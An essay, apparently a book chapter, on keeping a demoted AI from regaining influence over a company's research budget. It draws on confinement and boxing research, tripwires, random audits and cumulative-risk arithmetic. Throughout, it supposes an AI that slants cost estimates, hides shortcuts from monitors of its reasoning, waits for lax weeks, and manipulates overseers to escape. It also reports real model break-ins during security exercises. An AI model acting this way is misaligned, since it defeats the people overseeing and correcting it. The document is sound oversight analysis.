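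People feared a persuasive AI long before these experiments. In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began running a game in which he played an AI confined to a computer. A volunteer, the gatekeeper, had to talk with him by text for at least two hours and could let him out by saying so. The gatekeepers were confident at the start that they would refuse, but they let him out in the first two games, and in three of five overall.

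The players agreed to keep the conversations secret, so nobody else can tell why the gatekeepers gave in. They may have heard an argument that a real AI could use, responded to Yudkowsky's personal skill, or had a reason specific to the game, such as thinking that losing would draw attention to the danger of AI. Five volunteers would be a small sample even with full transcripts. The games made many people take persuasion seriously, but they are weak evidence of how often it would work. They also tested a single dramatic decision, while the company's staff make hundreds of small ones.

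### How people use advice they have doubts about

The executives can overrule the AI whenever they like, but this protects the company only if they overrule it when it is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested this with advice that was right in 75% of trials and wrong in 25%. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of all trials, made up of 9.7% in which it was wrong and 20.8% in which it was right. So they rejected only about 39% of the wrong advice, and about 28% of the right advice. Richer ways of presenting the advice changed how often people followed it, but did not help them tell good advice from bad.

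The participants would have been right in 75% of trials if they had never overruled the AI, but with their overrides they were right in at most about 64%. A manager who kept a similar record at the company would have good reason to tell the analyst to stop overruling the AI, which would give the AI its influence back. But average accuracy doesn't show whether the errors lean in one direction. If most of the errors favoured batteries, the manager would have brought back the fault that led to the AI's demotion.

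People also find it hard to stay undecided once an answer is available. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could answer a question or admit they didn't know. The AI advice was usually wrong, yet people with access to it almost stopped saying "I don't know" and gave more wrong answers with higher confidence. When nothing was at stake, people with the AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers they could have reached themselves.

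When people were rewarded for accuracy, they consulted the AI less, admitted ignorance somewhat more often and gave more accurate answers, but they still admitted ignorance far less often than people who had no AI. Advice that is wrong most of the time is a severe test, and a company would probably notice a system that bad within weeks. The finding matters more for questions whose answers nobody can check soon, such as which line of research will produce useful results in ten years. "We don't know" may be the right answer to such questions, and the executives are less likely to give it if the AI has already supplied a number.

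None of these participants had taken authority away from an AI after finding a fault in it. Executives who had done so might be more careful, at least in the first months.

### The return of GPT-4o

User demand led OpenAI to restore a model it had withdrawn. When the company launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Users protested, and within days Sam Altman, the chief executive, said paying users could keep it, as Fortune (2026) recounts. Some users had built their work around the model's speed and flexibility, according to VentureBeat, and others had formed strong emotional bonds with it.

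The reprieve lasted about six months. OpenAI (2026) explained in January that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said that it had since given newer models more personality and more settings for tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Users protested again, sending thousands of messages during a live podcast with Altman, but OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. Business customers could keep using it in their customised versions of ChatGPT until April 3, and OpenAI said that it would remain available to developers through its programming interface.

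In this case, pressure from users reversed a decision. There is no evidence that GPT-4o planned its return, and the protests can be explained without such a plan. OpenAI's withdrawal of the model also differed from the executives' demotion of their AI, because OpenAI was replacing an old product with a new one. Still, a model's character can help keep it in use without any plan. Engadget's *OpenAI has officially retired the controversial GPT-4o model* calls it "notoriously sycophantic", meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Training that rewards a model for pleasing its users will tend to produce models that users defend, even when those models have other faults.

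The later withdrawal probably succeeded because OpenAI gave notice and offered people much of what they had liked about the old model. If a company distrusts its AI, though, giving notice may also alert the AI to the plan. The company doesn't need to tell the AI that it is preparing a substitute for staff to use.

### The argument from competition

Competition could lead a company to lift the restriction even if its staff accept it. Suppose a competitor leaves its own AI in charge of the research budget and gains 2% a year in productivity over the company, which puts it 22% ahead after ten years. The company's executives might restore their AI's role long before then, without having learned anything new about its rankings.

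Kulveit and colleagues apply this reasoning to whole societies. They argue that the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Around 60% of US national income goes to workers, and consumers account for around 70% of spending, so firms need people to make things and to buy them. Governments need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives even autocrats some reason to keep the public content.

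If AI does the work better and more cheaply, this dependence weakens. Firms that give up strict human oversight outcompete those that keep it, and people earn a smaller share of what the economy produces. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. People might try to use politics to protect their place in the economy, but the firms that gain from automation can spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and opinion. Eventually people may be unable to change course. This could happen without any AI seeking power, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their developers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it. They offer some proposals but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

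People can begin handing influence back to AI while they still do part of the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) expects that people will first compete against teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams win business while their output reflects human values less well, important work drifts away from what people want. Rivalry between states adds to the pressure. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that once governments treat AI as a source of national power, slowing down to preserve human skills can look like weakness.

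The argument depends on its assumptions, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they take uninterrupted progress in AI for granted. Delegation is also much more common than disempowerment. People delegate decisions every day while keeping the ability to change the rules, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) identifies the danger as the permanent loss of that ability.

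Restricting an AI also doesn't always put a company at a competitive disadvantage. A rival that lets a biased AI run its budget will waste money on the wrong projects, and the cautious company may overtake it. The timing of these harms matters, because slower decisions hurt a company every month, whereas a company may take a decade to find out that it funded the wrong research.

### Costly limits that have held

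Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist the pressure to lose out eventually to those who don't. History contains some evidence against so strong a claim. The research group AI Impacts has looked for what it calls resisted technological temptations. In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, these are cases where someone might have gained a lot from a technology but held back over harms that would mostly fall on others. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws lessons from three:

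- **Nuclear power:** Italy banned it, and US safety rules raised the cost of building a plant roughly tenfold. Such limits sometimes cost a country tens of billions of dollars a year.
- **Geoengineering:** Cooling the planet artificially might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for a thousandth of that cost, but opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented most of the research.
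- **Human challenge trials:** Deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. Nobody ran such a trial for a covid vaccine until regulators had approved several by the usual methods.

These limits held for years against large incentives, whether or not they were wise, and Korzekwa thinks current nuclear safety rules are badly mistaken. He attributes the limits' survival to strong social norms backed by enforceable rules, and to regulators who get blamed when something they approved goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas gives a longer list in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). It includes most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began, and Maas suspects people underestimate how common restraint is because weapons that nobody built are easy to forget.

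AI differs from these cases in several ways. Korzekwa's biggest doubt about the evidence is that it is often unclear who would have profited. A drug company might have gained little from an earlier vaccine, even though society would have gained a lot. By contrast, a firm that hands its budget to a good AI keeps the profits. Maas adds that some of the abandoned technologies offered nothing to sell during development, whereas AI earns money at every stage. A reactor under construction is also easier to spot than an executive approving a plan without reading it.

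The company's restriction has one advantage over the historical cases, because it protects the company itself from bad rankings and so gives the executives a selfish reason to keep it. But the company's AI may well prepare the figures that the executives use to decide whether the restriction is still worth keeping, whereas none of the historical technologies, such as nuclear reactors, helped to run the institutions that restrained them.

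### When governments step in

An outside authority can take the decision away from people who depend on the system. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that to comply, the company had to disable both models for every customer.

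Unlike the executives in the example, the government acted because it feared that hostile people could "jailbreak" the models, or get round their safeguards against misuse. Anthropic replied that the one technique it had reviewed found only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. The government did not accuse the models of pursuing aims of their own, and Anthropic disclosed the models' break-ins during the cybersecurity exercises only at the end of July.

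In late June the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5, and on July 1 Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5. Anthropic had offered early access for federal testers, staff to work on the government's concerns, and a common scale for rating jailbreaks (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It also had a lot of money at stake because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The order shows that a government can shut off a leading system within hours, and that the system's owner will work hard to get it back. A model that wanted to return would have had Anthropic's help without asking for it.

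In November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a lasting international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and incidents, independent experts should be able to check their work, and AI should serve the public good. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

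To stop people from handing influence back, such an agreement would have to bind more than the developers of AI. The companies and ministries that use these systems decide how much to delegate, and none of the four guardrails limits that. The agreement would also have to bind rival states at the same time, or each could cite the other's progress as a reason to relax. Organisations would also have to remain able to use their power to step in. An organisation may keep the formal right to overrule its AI long after the last person who could do the work has left. An inspector could test this by asking it to make its decisions without the AI for a week.

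## What containment would have to withstand

An organisation that could manage without its AI for a week could contain it strictly, because it could refuse anything it couldn't check. Containment is harder for an organisation that depends on the AI's answers, because the AI can regain influence through those answers. Computer scientists worked on a similar problem long before AI advisers existed.

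### From untrusted programs to question-answering AI

When someone runs another person's program on confidential data, the program might pass that data to the program's owner. A tax program, for instance, needs its user's income figures. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to run such a program so that it could pass information only to its user.

Total isolation would stop a program from leaking information. The program would keep no memory from one use to the next and would never call on any other program. Lampson thought this quite impractical, because even routine requests to the operating system can carry information out. The alternative is to list every channel through which information could escape, then block each one. Lampson sorted the channels into storage that others can read later, legitimate outputs such as the bill for the service, and covert channels,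 which are side effects of running the program that nobody intended for communication. He doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately complex system. Since blocking them can also be expensive, he suggested that a customer who could accept some leakage might just limit the amount.

Limiting how much information gets out works better for protecting secrets than for preventing influence. A customer who limits a leak to ten bits has protected nearly all of a long file. But if the executives ask the AI whether the battery project is worth funding, its yes or no is a single bit that could determine where a third of the budget goes.

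Lampson also noted that a program that does its job badly leaves evidence in its wrong results, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign. A demoted AI that slants a cost estimate would in principle leave such evidence, but it may not turn up until somebody has built the project and added up the bills.

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examine an oracle AI, which acts in the world only by answering questions. This is close to what the company's AI became after its demotion. They found that even this narrow role presents considerable challenges. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe how most oracles would have a motive to gain more control over the world by manipulating their users through their answers. Their paper presents two designs meant to keep an oracle from manipulating people into releasing it, even under pessimistic assumptions.

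But a demoted AI regains influence as soon as people go back to following its answers, even if it is never released. In Lampson's terms, the answers are a legitimate channel, and the company can't close it without losing what it kept the AI for.

### Bostrom's four methods

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes four ways to limit what an AI can do, regardless of its goals. The first is isolation, which Bostrom calls boxing.

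| Method | What it might mean at the company | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | The AI has no accounts or network connection, and answers in a fixed form | People know every way out and won't open one themselves |
| Incentives | The AI does better by its own standards if it complies | People know what it wants, and it believes they will deliver |
| Stunting | The AI gets less data or computing power | Some level of ability is both useful and safe |
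| Tripwires | A warning sign shuts the AI down automatically | The alarm detects the right thing, and people leave it switched on |

Isolation can be physical or informational. According to a summary of Bostrom's chapter from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, physical isolation may have subtle weaknesses nobody has thought of, and may give the AI's owners a false sense of security. Informational isolation limits what passes in and out, in the extreme case to typed questions and yes-or-no answers. Bostrom argues that perfect isolation is virtually impossible because any interaction between the AI and a person compromises it.

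His most exact proposal for incentives concerns an AI that wants only to receive secret codes. People create the codes before they build the AI, hand them over one at a time, and destroy the rest if it ever tries to take them. The first code gives the AI 99% of all the value it could ever get, the second 99% of what remains, and so on. Suppose defecting carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next code and all later ones. Defecting is then worth at most 98% of the maximum, however many codes a successful theft would bring. If cooperating carries less than a 1% risk of the same loss, the next code alone makes cooperating worth more than 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01% of the maximum. So the AI cooperates, and it has little use for long-term plans because nearly all the value lies in the next code.

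The margin is thin, and the AI might not trust the people who hold the codes. They could become incapacitated, lose their positions, or fail to recognise that the AI had done what they asked, and it might take dangerous precautions against any of these. The scheme also starts with an AI whose developers chose its goal precisely, and the company can't assume this is true of its own AI.

Tripwires react to warning signs and, unlike stunting, leave the AI's abilities alone. Bostrom distinguishes tripwires that detect new abilities, suspicious changes in the AI's internal processing, and behaviour such as an attempt to use a closed account. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of reading group notes on Bostrom's book, mentions combining tripwires with "honey pots", tempting opportunities that reveal an AI's intentions if it takes them.

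A slanted cost estimate would set off none of these alarms unless the company had an independent estimate to compare it with. False alarms are also a problem. If staff ask 500 questions a week and one answer in a hundred sets off a false alarm, the AI will be stopped five times a week. IEET's summary includes Bostrom's warning that developers may grow impatient with tripwires that keep interrupting them, and the analyst with a deadline would be at least as impatient.

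### Why no test can recognise every harmful program

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) proves that no test can correctly predict for every program whether it will do harm. Such a test would solve much of the containment problem, because the company could run it before each of the AI's actions and block only the harmful ones.

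The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly in every case. If one could, somebody could write a second program that runs the first on its own code and then does the opposite of what the first predicted, which would make the prediction wrong.

Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harm would also solve the halting problem:

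1. Suppose a test exists that examines any program and its input, and always determines correctly whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I, sealed off from the outside world, and then does something harmful.
3. If T finishes, the new program goes on to do harm. If T runs forever, the new program never reaches the harmful step.
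4. Testing the new program for harm would therefore determine whether T finishes. This would work for every T and I, which Turing proved impossible, so the test can't exist.

This covers programs in general. Alfonseca and colleagues apply it to a superintelligence by assuming that the machine could run any program and that its input might be as complex as the state of the world. They add that by a related result, Rice's theorem, no general test can determine whether a program is superintelligent either, so people might not know when such a machine existed.

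### What the theorem leaves open

The result depends on a demanding definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm *and lets it act when there isn't*. A switch that always blocks the machine would meet the first condition without testing for harm, but it would fail the second because it would also block harmless actions.

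The company could also use a less extreme arrangement, approving only the kinds of action it knows how to check and refusing all others. For example, the AI might be able to start a computing job only if the job uses an approved program, reads files from a fixed list, and runs on a machine that stops it after an hour. The time limit means nobody has to predict whether the job would ever finish. This arrangement will refuse some harmless jobs. Turing's theorem allows a test that approves only what it can verify, although it rules out one that always reaches a correct verdict.

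Even a problem with no general solution can be solvable for a limited class of cases. The busy beaver problem, an example Alfonseca and colleagues use, asks which program of a given size writes the most symbols before it stops. No general method can answer it. When they wrote, about 40 programs with only five internal states were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the last of them.

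Alfonseca and colleagues considered restricted classes of programs and rejected them. Engineers already use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, for tasks such as scheduling trains. But Alfonseca and colleagues think that restrictions tight enough for formal verification would make a superintelligence useless for the problems people would want it to help with, such as epidemics, poverty and climate change. This argument about usefulness has much less force for an AI that checks spreadsheets and looks up what a supplier charged last year.

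The more serious limit for the company is that checking an action doesn't show how people will react to it. Software can confirm that a cost estimate is a number, that it falls within a plausible range and that the AI read only permitted files, but not that the estimate is honest. Refusing every action that can't be checked therefore works well against an AI that regains influence by acting directly, but poorly against one that does so by giving advice or choosing what the executives see.

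### Covering every route

Containment first has to cover every kind of influence. If the company closed the AI's computing accounts but still let it condense 200 proposals into twelve, the budget would go to much the same proposals as before. Lampson's customer had to list every channel for information, and the company has to do the same for influence. The list would include advice, delegated authority, control of what people see, execution, research findings and work on successor models.

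Like Lampson's customer, the company can't be sure its list is complete, but it can also check the decisions themselves. If battery projects win as often under the new rankings as they did under the AI's, the AI may still have some influence. Batteries may also just be a good investment, so this would be a reason to investigate rather than proof.

The systems that carry out the AI's actions also have to enforce its limits. A rule in the AI's instructions fails if the AI loses its record of the rule or never checks whether an approval still holds, as happened in the experiments with withdrawn approvals. Lampson assigned enforcement to the supervisor, the part of the computer system that runs other programs. At the company, the scheduling software should refuse a job from the AI, and the finance system should refuse its payments, whatever the AI's notes contain.

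An AI's advice leads to action when an executive approves something. A comparable limit would be a rule that nobody may approve a project until a named person has stated where the main figures came from and checked those that came from the AI. This limit is weaker than a closed account because people can follow the rule carelessly.

A restriction must also last as long as the reason for it. Temporary exceptions often outlive their purpose, and an AI that expects people to lose interest can wait. The company can make every exception expire after a week unless somebody renews it, and keep the restriction in force until somebody responsible decides to end it. The restriction should also apply to copies and upgrades. Otherwise, a new version of the AI could start with the permissions the old one had before its demotion, which would end the restriction without anyone deciding to do so.

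### How small risks add up

Containment that has to last for years needs a much lower risk of failure than containment for a week. Suppose the company's measures have a 0.1% chance of failing in any given week, and that what happens in one week has no effect on the others. The chance of at least one failure in five years, or 260 weeks, is

1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁶⁰ ≈ 0.23

or about 23%. To keep the five-year chance down to 1%, the company would have to reduce the weekly chance to about 0.004%, roughly a twenty-sixth of what it was.

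The weeks will hardly be independent, because both sides can learn. The company may repair weaknesses as it finds them, while the AI may find out what its overseers check and when they are busy. Even slow learning makes a large difference over five years:

| Weekly chance of failure | Chance of at least one failure in 260 weeks |
|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% | 23% |
| Starts at 0.1% and falls by a hundredth of its value each week | 9% |
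| Starts at 0.1% and rises by a hundredth of its value each week | 71% |

In the last case, the weekly chance is still only 1.3% at the end of the five years, so nobody watching week to week would see anything dramatic.

The company learns mainly from failures and near misses that it notices. Clumsy attempts by an AI show its overseers where the gaps are, but they learn nothing from an AI that waits, while it may be learning from them. An AI that can tell which weeks are weakest can also choose when to act. The average weekly risk is therefore misleading, because the measures have to hold in the worst week of the year, perhaps when the people who check the figures are on holiday.

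Dependence between weeks can also make the total risk smaller. Suppose the 0.1% is the chance that the company left one serious gap at the start, which the AI would find and use immediately. If nothing happens in the first week, there was no such gap. Later weeks then add no risk, so the five-year total stays at about 0.1%. To estimate long-term risk, the company therefore has to know whether the weekly figure comes from a fixed flaw like this or from new mistakes that people could make each week, which would add to the total.

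### Assuming the AI may not cooperate

Containment has to hold as the AI's abilities grow. A company that tested its measures on last year's model doesn't know how they will work on this year's, and even an unchanged model can do more when staff connect it to new tools. A measure that relies on the AI not noticing something, such as a hidden tripwire or an unannounced check, weakens as the AI gets better at noticing. Removing access altogether is more reliable, though a more capable AI may find a route that nobody had listed. The company should repeat its tests after each upgrade, preferably with a stronger system than the one it is restricting, and keep the new version under the old limits or tighter ones until it has the results.

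An AI may also only appear to behave well, and pressure to look good can make this worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run with penalties on a model's written reasoning. The penalties cut the model's talk of shortcuts by 61%, but signs of shortcuts rose by 26%, and the share taken silently grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. A company that penalised its AI for every open mention of the budget might similarly get an AI that mentions the budget less but influences it just as much.

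A clean record is therefore a poor reason to relax the limits. Suppose the executives think there is a 20% chance that the AI is only waiting for an opportunity. Suppose also that an AI that was waiting would get through a year without a visible lapse 95% of the time, while one that had accepted its demotion would never have a lapse. After a faultless year, the executives should lower their estimate only from 20% to about 19%. They would learn far more from a situation in which the two kinds of AI would probably behave differently. For example, staff could ask a question whose answer they can check themselves, where an honest answer would count against the AI.

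Containment shouldn't depend on other AI systems that may share the same aims. Under Lampson's transitivity rule, if a confined program calls an untrusted program, that program must be confined too. So if the company's AI can pass work to an assistant program, the limits on the AI must also cover the assistant. The rule also bears on monitoring. If two monitors each miss one attempt in ten, and their misses are unrelated, one attempt in a hundred gets past both. But if the second monitor is a copy of the first, it misses the same attempts, so one in ten still gets past both.

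Bostrom suggests building several oracles with slightly different code and information, and showing people an answer only if all of them agree. This would help against a fault in only one of them. It would help much less if all the oracles had learned from the same training data to favour batteries, since they could then give the same slanted answer without communicating. A monitor with a different origin is better than a copy, but the company needs a person, or a simple program whose workings people understand, to check the most important figures.

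### Surviving mistakes and repairing damage

People will make mistakes while operating the containment, and the pressures that lead them to hand influence back will make some of those mistakes more likely. No single mistake should undo the restriction. For example, if the list of permitted actions fails to load, the software should refuse every action, so that the error leaves the AI with too little access rather than too much. Changes to the restriction could require two people from different departments, at least one of whom has nothing to gain from the AI's help.

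Strict containment procedures can cause mistakes. If an urgent and harmless request takes three weeks to approve, staff will work around the procedure without recording what they did. A fast official route for exceptions would probably be safer than a slow one that people avoid, provided the exceptions expire.

Even careful measures sometimes fail, so the company has to be able to detect a failure and recover from it. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI can do, and that people can't contain what they can't see. Verma was writing after the break-ins of 2026, which led AI laboratories to tighten their restrictions quickly. The warning applies well to the company's case because an AI that slants estimates leaves no signs of a break-in.

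Random checks are one way to look for a failure that leaves no trace. Suppose the AI slants one answer in twenty, and each month staff pick 20 answers at random and redo them without its help. The chance of finding at least one slanted answer is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, in the first month and about 95% within three months. This assumes the AI can't predict which answers they'll pick and that redoing an answer would expose the slant. The second assumption is reasonable for an estimate of construction costs but doubtful for a forecast of which research will pay off in ten years. An AI that slants only the few answers that matter most would be harder to catch, so staff should check important answers more often.

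To recover, the company needs records that the AI can't alter, an untouched copy of the original proposals, and people who can redo the last allocation without the AI. It also has to know where the AI's answers went. If some of them became training examples for a successor model, that model needs correcting too. The company can't get back the money it spent on a half-built desalination plant, so it makes sense to check irreversible decisions most thoroughly beforehand and rely on later correction for the rest.

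If the company detects and reverses half of all failures before they do lasting harm, the chance of a lasting failure over five years falls from 23% to about 12%. Halving the rate of failure would have the same effect, but faster detection may be easier to achieve.

### Buying time

Supporters and critics of containment agree that it can help but isn't enough on its own. *Superintelligence 13* compares limits on an AI's abilities to slowing down AI research, which could help while people look for something better but wouldn't solve the problem. Bostrom too recommends such limits as a supplement to giving an AI the right motives. The two sides disagree mainly about how capable a system can become before containment no longer gives people any extra time.

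The case for containing systems of limited ability is fairly good. The company knows roughly what its AI can do and can close the AI's accounts, and an attempt to regain influence would probably take several steps, any of which might go wrong. Containment is also much easier to justify if people plan to end it than if it has to last indefinitely. If the executives need two years to train a replacement they trust, measures with a constant 0.1% weekly risk of failure would have about a 10% chance of failing in that time, compared with 23% over five years.

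Some people also doubt that a much more capable AI would be hard to contain. *Superintelligence 13* cites the science writer Brian Clegg, who thinks Bostrom gives too little thought to cutting the power, if necessary by shutting down the power station. It also quotes Kevin Kelly, who regards the matter as an engineering problem, because people will reprogram an AI if they don't like what it does. Both answers assume that people notice something wrong and agree to act. That is plausible if the system causes obvious damage, but the executives would have no reason to cut the power to an AI whose estimates they believed.

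The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that confinement is intrinsically impractical. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with only limited contact with masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, the prisoner has more than eleven days to think for each of the masters' seconds. Over the years, he thought, the prisoner could surely devise helpful advice that would incidentally set the prisoner free.

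Thinking faster than its operators is not enough for a confined AI to escape. If they ask it twenty narrow questions a month and check every answer, it has plenty of time to think about each one but few chances to use the result. Vinge's argument is strongest where the operators want advice they can't check, since they must either ignore it or trust it. Getting such advice is also why people would build a much more capable AI. Containment could be very strong if people asked the AI for almost nothing, but would weaken as they asked for more of what only it could provide.

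Nobody has tested containment on a superintelligence, so the view that it must eventually fail rests on arguments like Vinge's. The break-ins by Claude models during cybersecurity exercises are evidence of a more ordinary failure, in which a configuration error had undone the containment before any model had to find a way out.

Containing one AI doesn't stop somebody less careful from building an unrestricted one that overtakes it. *Superintelligence 13* suggests that this worry may be too pessimistic, because a restricted AI might be almost as useful as one that shares people's goals, or might at least help them reach a more stable situation. The company could use two years of containment to find out why the rankings favoured projects that needed the AI's help, and to train people to rank projects themselves. If it does neither, it will face the same decision afterwards with staff who depend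 more on the AI.
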